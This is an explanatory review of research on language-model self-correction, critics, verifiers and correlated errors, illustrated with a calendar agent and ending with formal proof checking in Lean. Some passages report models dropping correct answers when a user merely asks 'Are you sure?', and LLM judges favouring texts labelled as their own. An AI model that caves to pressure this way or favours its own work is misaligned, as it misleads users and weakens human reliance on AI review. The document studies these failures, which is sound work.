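Some early studies reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that access to the correct answers had inflated those results. The software stopped the review as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could not lower its score by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

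Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure and then removed the correct answers, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with correct answers available | Reviewed without them |
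|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the correct answers to mark GPT-3.5's responses would have raised its score even if it had not reviewed its reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options whenever the software marked it wrong, two more guesses would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

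When GPT-3.5 reviewed its work without access to the correct answers, it kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it did change an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. The size of the loss depended on how the review prompt was worded. With the mildest of three prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each test, but no prompt raised scores.

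Other comparisons had also favoured self-review. In one method, three copies of a model debate their answers over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, an earlier study had given the model useful instructions only in the review prompt. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and the review lowered the score to 75.1%.

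A little arithmetic shows why reviews can easily do harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *b*

The review raises accuracy only if *r*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers it corrects, *b* is the share of right answers it makes wrong, and *a* is the accuracy before the review. GPT-4 first scored 95.5% in maths, so *r* would have to be more than 21 times *b*.

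A model can lose accuracy when challenged even if it changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models after their first answer, and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but because about 88% of its first answers were right, its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

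The challenges added pressure but no information about the question. Across all the models, "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but a request to double-check still gives the calendar agent no information about time zones.

### Self-Correction Bench

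A model might miss an error because it can't recognise the error, or because the error is in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks a question, such as what 1 + 1 is, and gives the wrong answer 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software inserts the wrong answer into the model's reply as if the model had written it. The model then continues the reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the error.

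The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, and measured the difference as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

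A model that does equally well in both versions has a blind spot of zero. On the school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 97%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger commercial model, had one of 41.4%.

Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table shows the average accuracy in each condition.

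| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these mistakes but did not usually reconsider statements in their own replies.

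The habit probably depends on the examples used in training. In five common training sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 and 170. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the latter sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. (Part of this came from the model getting worse at correcting the user. On school maths, that accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while accuracy on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.)

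The benchmark is a limited test of self-review. Every answer in it is wrong, so the results don't measure whether "Wait" also leads models to change right answers to wrong ones. When the error is in a user's message, the model also begins a new reply, which is a natural place to object. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of who seems to have written the error.

Most importantly, the inserted errors are ones the model might never have made. Tsui also took real errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. Changing the apparent author would therefore have fixed only a small share of them, perhaps because some of the rest are beyond the models' ability.

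More recent models are still influenced by who a text is said to be written by. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own than to texts labelled as another model's. The analysis found little sign that the models preferred texts they had actually written, after it controlled for other factors and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied between texts.

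A model's bias toward its own work also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted correct changes to their own drafts when a program could check compliance with the instructions, and found little or no bias. Models may favour their own work less when the standard is that explicit.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

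Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain Tsui's result with linear algebra. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. An error changes this state slightly, and a matrix *J* describes how the change carries over from one step to the next. Multiplying the matrices for all *T* steps gives the effect over the whole text:

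*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*ₜ, with *t* = *T*

The theory depends on the spectral radius of *F*, ρ, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When *F* is applied repeatedly, any small change shrinks to nothing if ρ is below 1, and some changes grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu's central theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The idea is that a growing error makes the model at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one.

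The theorem assumes that no single step can enlarge a change by more than a fixed factor, that each step adds something to the previous hidden state, and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of each training update, applies to a separate result about training. The assumptions are fairly mild, but the proof also needs claims that don't follow from them.

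One of these is the claim that an error shrinks whenever the spectral radius ρ is below 1. That is true if *F* acts many times, but an error passes through a text only once, and a single application can enlarge it. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has ρ = 0.5, yet it turns the error (0, 1) into (10, 0.5).

The proof also assumes that a model can detect errors that fade but not errors that grow. It exempts errors in a user's message because they enter as text. But in Tsui's experiment, the software inserts errors as text in both the user's message and the model's own reasoning, and the same network processes them.

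The explanation of "Wait" has a more basic problem. According to the theory, a word triggers a correction if its effect on the hidden state, κ, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with 0.026, the threshold at ρ = 0.95. But the theory predicts no blind spot at that value of ρ, so "Wait" has nothing to repair. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it vacuous. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, that κ is below the threshold, before concluding that κ must be above it.

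The measurements fit the theory's main prediction. Two ordinary models had a spectral radius (ρ) of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had a ρ of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the two pairs also differ in their training, which is Tsui's explanation for the difference in blind spots. The four blind spots average 35.7%, but the main results give 64.5% for the same four models, so the figures aren't fully consistent. The spectral radius may be a useful predictor, but the theory doesn't yet explain why the blind spot exists.

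### What the reviewer shares with the author

A model can miss errors in its own reasoning even when it checks that reasoning in a fresh session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that a model tends to accept its own flawed arguments when it writes and checks a proof in the same session. The project's earliest attempts used separate calls to the same model for writing and checking, so the checker didn't see the writer's earlier reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. These are observations from building the system, not a controlled comparison, but they fit Tsui's result for real errors.

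A model can make a mistake in one answer and avoid it in another. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote over nine answers from the same model was 88.2% accurate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, so many of the model's errors must have been slips that it usually avoids. If the calendar agent overlooks the `Z` one time in ten, a second, independent reading will probably reveal the mistake. Rereading won't help if the agent always ignores the `Z`, because every reading will give the same wrong time.

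A model can also be unable to recognise a bad argument, whoever wrote it. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could judge if single reasoning steps were correct, using 4,640 steps that covered 232 kinds of fallacy. Half the steps were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Most models scored between 60% and 80%, and GPT-4 scored 87.7%. If its errors were independent, GPT-4 would judge all five steps of a five-step argument correctly only about 52% of the time.

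Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of maths problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected only 16.7% of its errors. By the formula above, reviewing its answers would lower GPT-3.5's accuracy if it changed more than 13.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 1.1% for DeepSeek. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, but DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections.

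The same study found that noticing and fixing errors are partly separate. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. It presumably corrected some by solving the problem again, without recognising that its first answer was wrong.

### When checking is easier than solving

The main reply to the argument is that a model may be able to check an answer it couldn't reliably find. For example, it is harder to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 than to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check can reveal an error without outside information because the calculation gives the model a result it didn't have before.

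There is some evidence from mathematics that models can catch some of their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models judge each step of their own solutions and compared their judgements with human annotators'. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would only have matched its rate of correct steps, so each model must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

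*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. If a question has one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. But if many answers are correct, a solver needs to find only one, perhaps an easy one, while a checker has to judge whatever it receives. For example, it is easy to draw two networks of points and lines with different structures by giving one an extra line, but it can be much harder to tell whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure.

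A model that doesn't know a fact, such as who runs a school, may also be unable to judge a suggested answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no advantage for checking over answering when Qwen-2 was given factual questions. The paper argues that this result reflects how thoroughly the training data covered those facts, and that the advantage exists for other facts.

The calendar agent has tasks of both kinds. Finding an hour that suits five people requires searching five calendars, while checking a proposed hour requires only one comparison per person. But if the agent reports that no such hour exists, checking its answer means repeating the search.

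Even an easy check fails if it reuses the faulty premise. The agent correctly compared 10:00 with 10:00, but it would have been more likely to find the mistake if the review had required it to copy each time from the calendar's reply, including the `Z`, and convert it to local time.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses a similar approach for proofs. It requires the model to write out every detail of an argument, which can expose errors that the model is more likely to miss when simply asked whether the proof contains a mistake.

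### Reviews that follow a schema

A developer might try to make self-review more careful by requiring a fixed form. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on questions that require facts from two passages. When an answer was wrong, the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for the next attempt. The types were looking in the wrong passage, failing to connect two facts, inventing information, drawing a wrong inference, and giving the right answer in the wrong format. Constrained decoding ensured that every review followed the form.

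The comparison group wrote its reviews as free text and answered 50 of the 100 questions correctly. With the schema, the model answered 38 correctly. In 96 of the 100 first reviews, it attributed the error to the format of the answer, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. The reviews were well formed, but most did not identify the errors in the reasoning, even though the software had already marked the answer wrong and the model only had to find the cause.

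Some of those diagnoses were reasonable. One question asked over how many centuries people had built a group of dwellings, and "Three" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "three centuries". The schema helped in such cases because the structured review specified exactly what to write. The free-text review noted that the answer was right, but the model then gave the same answer again.

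In another case, the model was asked whether the band Lawson or American Music Club had more members. It correctly answered "Lawson" on its second attempt, but the scoring marked it wrong. The next review attributed this nonexistent error to a failure to find the right information and advised that American Music Club probably had more members. The model ignored the advice, answered "Lawson" again and passed.

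The test shows that requiring a field for the error type doesn't make the model choose the right type, just as a required `start` field doesn't make it choose the right time. It is not firm evidence that a schema makes reviews worse. The drop from 50 to 38 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059), and the test used only one small model. Zhou had also chosen 55 of the questions because a free-text loop had already solved them, which favoured the comparison group.

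### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often write "Wait" without prompting. In Tsui's benchmark, their blind spot was small or negative. When the error was in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 90.8%. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2%, so much of the difference seems to come from the habit of reconsidering.

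Reasoning models are also less affected by earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up a number for each new word and adding it. They then replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Ordinary models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, while reasoning models were unaffected.

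These results largely overturn the premise about a model's own text, at least for errors that researchers insert, but the evidence is much less favourable for errors the models make themselves.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On school maths, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning still led to a wrong one. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 42.7% of the errors on school maths and 81.9% on a harder test.

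Without inserted errors, the models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all questions, but this figure is low partly because their reasoning was usually right. Based on the published percentages, when their reasoning was wrong, they still gave the right answer between 0% and about 11% of the time, depending on the model and test. This is far below the rate for inserted errors.

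In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after first reaching an answer. Across eight models and five maths tests, more than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The extra reasoning took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reconsidered their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

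In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) similarly found, across more than a million reasoning traces, that models rarely changed their approach and that doing so seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider did help when it was very uncertain, so reconsidering may be most useful when an agent has reason to doubt its first attempt. According to *FoE* (2026), reflection removed only a very small share of errors, and models that had moved on to alternative solutions more often failed to correct an error or only appeared to correct it.

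These studies may understate how much reasoning models correct themselves. Errors still present when a model states an answer are the ones it failed to correct earlier, and Kang and colleagues did not count changes made before the first answer. But someone who relies on a final review needs it to catch those remaining errors. If the calendar agent has misread the time zone throughout its reasoning, its confirmation at the end is weak evidence that 10:00 is free.

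Training aimed directly at self-assessment can do better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to give up to 0.76 points for the proof and up to 0.24 for assessing it accurately. A wrong proof earned nothing if the model called it correct, but up to 0.24 if the model identified the flaw. A correct proof earned the full point only if the model also recognised it as correct.

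After this training, the proofs improved over successive rounds of self-review. In a much larger search, the same model wrote dozens of proofs and checked each one 64 times, and human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model can't usefully check its own work. But the verifier first learned to find flaws from proofs that human experts had graded, so the model did rely on outside information, which it received during training instead of during the review.

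Such training is harder when correct answers are scarce. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also improved self-correction, but its method needs problems with known answers. A developer could generate thousands of calendar lookups in different time zones and calculate the right answers, but doing the same for the causes of server faults would be much harder. A trained model may also become too cautious, according to the paper, and try to correct reasoning that was already valid. If an agent is usually right, even a small increase in these unnecessary corrections can outweigh the benefit of the errors it fixes.

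## What makes a critic independent, and how much does it catch?

A critic is any person, model or program that judges an agent's work. Suppose the calendar agent plans to move Sam Patel's meeting to 10:00 on Tuesday, which looked free only because the agent overlooked the `Z` in a timestamp. A critic that also overlooks the `Z` will approve the plan, and the user can't tell this approval from approval of a correct plan.

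A critic is independent of an agent if its misses coincide with the agent's errors no more often than they would by chance. Using a different prompt, model or company may make a critic more independent, but doesn't guarantee it. An independent critic can also still miss many errors. For example, one that flags steps by tossing a coin is independent of the agent but misses half the errors.

### How misses and false alarms add up

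Suppose an agent gets 200 of 1,000 steps wrong. A critic that catches 70% of errors finds 140 and leaves 60. But if half the errors come from a weakness the critic shares, it misses those 100 and catches 70% of the other 100, so 130 errors remain. A developer who tested this critic on a different agent's errors might measure a catch rate of 70%, but its rate for this agent is 35%.

Suppose a second critic also catches 70% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the first critic's, it finds 42 of the remaining 60 and leaves 18. If it misses the same errors as the first critic, all 60 remain.

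Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the agent and the critic each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an hour is free. The agent is wrong on 20% and the critic on 30%. They are both wrong on 60 questions if the correlation between their errors is 0, and on 130 if it is 0.38. The maximum is 200, which would happen if the critic repeated all the agent's errors.

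Critics also flag correct steps. The table shows what happens when a critic catches 70% of wrong steps and flags 10% of correct ones.

| | 200 of 1,000 steps wrong | 10 of 1,000 steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 140 | 7 |
| Right steps flagged | 80 | 99 |
| All flags | 220 | 106 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 7% |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but nearly all its flags on the more reliable agent are false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to look into each flag, checking all 106 takes about three and a half hours and finds seven errors. For half the flags to be right, the critic's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%. An unchanged critic that worked well may therefore become a nuisance as the agent gets more reliable.

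### The same model in a fresh context

A critic run in a new session doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning, which helps because models seldom reconsider statements in their own replies. But the critic has no new knowledge, so it will mostly catch occasional slips rather than habitual mistakes.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports an early test of this arrangement. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it in a separate request, then received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and plan a series of actions such as stacking blocks.

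Self-criticism made the results worse in almost every task, in large part because GPT-4 often rejected its own correct solutions. When Stechly and colleagues replaced the critic with a program that checked solutions exactly, performance rose substantially. It hardly mattered whether the program explained the mistake or only reported that there was one. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 was only asked the original question again until the program accepted an answer.

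Repeating the question can work well when the critic is accurate. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the critic accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, the model will succeed within 15 attempts about 96% of the time. If the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts will be right only 43% of the time, and allowing more attempts won't improve that.

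Models newer than GPT-4 are better at judging solutions, but a separate review by the model that wrote the solution still seems to add little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models with up to 72 billion parameters judge solutions to nine kinds of problem. They measured a critic's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

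In the example with 200 wrong steps, the critic accepts 720 right steps and 60 wrong ones. About 92.3% of the accepted steps are right, compared with 80% of all steps, so the gain is 12.3 percentage points. With the shared blind spot, the critic accepts 130 wrong steps and the gain falls to 4.7 percentage points.

Models gained least from judging their own solutions. The gain was close to zero for the reasoning models from Qwen3 and DeepSeek, probably because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of solutions from the two older families.

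### A different model

A critic from another developer was trained differently, so it may have different habits. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from critics outside their own family. They also found that the more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Some of the advantage may arise because many of the solutions a strong model judges from other families come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes.

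Models from different developers still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so the most accurate critics may also be the least independent.

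Shared errors limit the benefit of polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the number is:

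effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The nine judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The same formula gives a limit of about 2.6 votes for any number of judges with that correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

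Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families prevents shared errors. They had fifteen open models judge whether short claims were true. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. Correlation therefore added four percentage points. Most of the shared errors occurred because both models were often wrong, so a more accurate critic can be a better choice than a more independent one.

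The comparison between families used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

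The results of Gorbett and colleagues seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, possibly because the two studies set different tasks. In Lu and colleagues' study, the critic judges a solution that another model wrote, and may be too ready to accept one that resembles its own. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short claim, so neither could be swayed by the other's reasoning. They also turned off the models' written reasoning. An agent's critic usually reads what the agent wrote, which is closer to the task Lu and colleagues set.

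Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues had each model judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept the same contradictory pair, they share an error. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false.

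This test can't detect consistent errors. If the agent and the critic both overlook the `Z`, both will report that 10:00 is free and deny that it is taken.

### Verifiers that check each step

A critic can judge each step as the agent takes it, before later steps build on a mistake. The critic can be an ordinary model with instructions, or a model trained on examples of right and wrong steps. The trained critic gets new information from those examples. If people or programs have labelled them correctly, it may learn to notice mistakes that it would otherwise have made.

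*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ordinary models work as critics. The researchers collected 1,000 runs in which agents answered questions, called tools or served customers, and had experts label all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps include a reasonable attempt to open a page that turns out to be missing. Steps that depend on an earlier error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

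The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The best proprietary and open models both labelled too many steps as helpful, so they were more likely to miss errors than to raise false alarms. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, because it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful.

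Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, which raised its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Both sets came from the same four benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

An imperfect critic can still help choose between several attempts. Fan and colleagues had critics choose one of eight attempts at each question in the GAIA benchmark. The most common answer was right 49.1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also considered the individual steps. A perfect critic would have reached 77.4%, because all eight attempts were wrong on the remaining questions.

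*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports similar gains on maths competitions. Using a language model to choose among several answers raised accuracy on AIME problems from 71.5% to 90.0%. Choosing is easier than approving a single answer, since the critic only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) also tests whether critics can choose between a right and a wrong tool call given the same history. A critic that monitors a running agent, however, usually sees only one call and has to decide whether it is good enough.

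More attempts also give a critic more chances to accept a wrong answer. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B without further training chose the right answer to 53.0% of maths problems when it had 32 candidates for each, and 51.0% when it had 128. With the same increase in candidates, a verifier based on Qwen3-4B and trained to investigate answers in several steps improved from 73.8% to 79.0%.

### Critics with tools and source documents

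A critic with tools can get information that the agent didn't have or didn't use, for example by searching the web, running a program or checking the calendar again. This differs from giving the same material to another model, because the tool's result doesn't depend on either model's opinion.

An early system of this kind, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-3.5 answer factual questions, search Google for evidence about its answers and revise them up to three times. Averaged over three sets of 500 questions, its score for matching the words of the reference answers rose from 62.1 to 69.8 out of 100. When the model wrote the evidence itself instead of searching, the score rose only to 64.4.

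The tool mattered less in maths. GPT-3.5 solved 72.5% of a set of school maths problems by writing short programs. Reviewing the programs raised this to 78.2% when the model could see the result of running them, and to 77.0% when it couldn't. A model can often recheck a calculation by itself, which it can't do for a fact it never learned. With an older model, text-davinci-003, the review raised the score from 70.1% to 72.2% with the results but lowered it to 68.3% without them.

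Running the code can be an especially informative way to check programming work. *R2V Agent* (2026) describes one verifier that runs code and another, for command-line tasks, that runs nothing. Given one successful run and one failed run, the first verifier would score the successful run higher about 86% of the time, and the second about 51%, barely better than guessing. The two verifiers worked on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

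A critic can also check an agent's reasoning against documents. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier for questions that require several facts from different passages. The answering model has to write one fact at a time. To answer where a film's director was born, for example, it first writes who directed the film and then where that person was born. After each step, the verifier checks whether the passages support it. If they don't, the verifier labels the type of error and suggests a correction, and the answering model redoes the step before continuing.

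Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B, on 11,500 examples of valid and invalid reasoning. They tested it with five answering models on 3,000 questions, each with ten passages. The table shows how many final answers were right.

| Answering model | No checking | Checks itself | SAFE's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
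| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

Self-checking lowered average accuracy slightly, although it helped Llama considerably. SAFE helped every model. The Qwen3 8B result shows that a useful critic doesn't have to come from another model family. The verifier started out as the same model as the one answering and read the same passages. Only its training differed, yet accuracy rose by nearly six points, whereas self-checking had lowered it by three.

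Some of the gain seems to come from the verifier solving questions rather than catching errors, since all five models finished within two points of each other. A second experiment supports this. Gemma answered 81.9% of questions correctly when the verifier only explained what was wrong, and 85.5% when it only suggested a correction. The gain might be smaller on less tidy questions, because Kwon and colleagues removed test questions whose reasoning they couldn't trace through the passages.

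Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0%, in tests with only 300 questions each. Kwon and colleagues also found that the verifier didn't help in some cases because the answering model repeated its mistake after receiving a correct suggestion.

New information helped most clearly when a passage that the answer depended on had been removed. Models answered 44.9% of these questions correctly, and 85.8% when a version of the verifier detected the gap and wrote a search query for the missing passage. But the verifier judges a step only by whether the documents support it. If a passage contains an out-of-date ranking, like the one of China's richest people in the earlier example, the verifier will approve the outdated name.

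### Sound verifiers and the Riemann hypothesis

A sound verifier never accepts a result that violates a formally stated requirement. The programs in Stechly and colleagues' experiments are simple examples. To check a coloured network, the program looks at every connection and rejects the solution if any has the same colour at both ends. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the model found the solution or how convincing the model's explanation is.

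The verifier guarantees only that the output meets the requirement it checks. In the 24 puzzle, the requirement must specify which four numbers the player may use, because otherwise 12 + 12 would always pass. A program that rejects overlapping events would catch the calendar agent's overlooked `Z` every time, but it would still let the agent move the wrong Sam's meeting to a free hour.

The most impressive example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules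 of logic, usually by a computer.

A person who read one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read the proof. The Lean community confirmed that it was correct within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The published code compiles without errors.
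3. The theorem the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several separate proof checkers accept the proof.

A proof checker is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published shortly before the proof, mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. Several people had written independent checkers, some in other programming languages, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent.

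Other mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) reports that a separately written checker called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) obtained the same results with nanoda and other checkers.

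Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. This is not a concern here because the result came from the checkers rather than from Claude's judgment. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone can rerun them.

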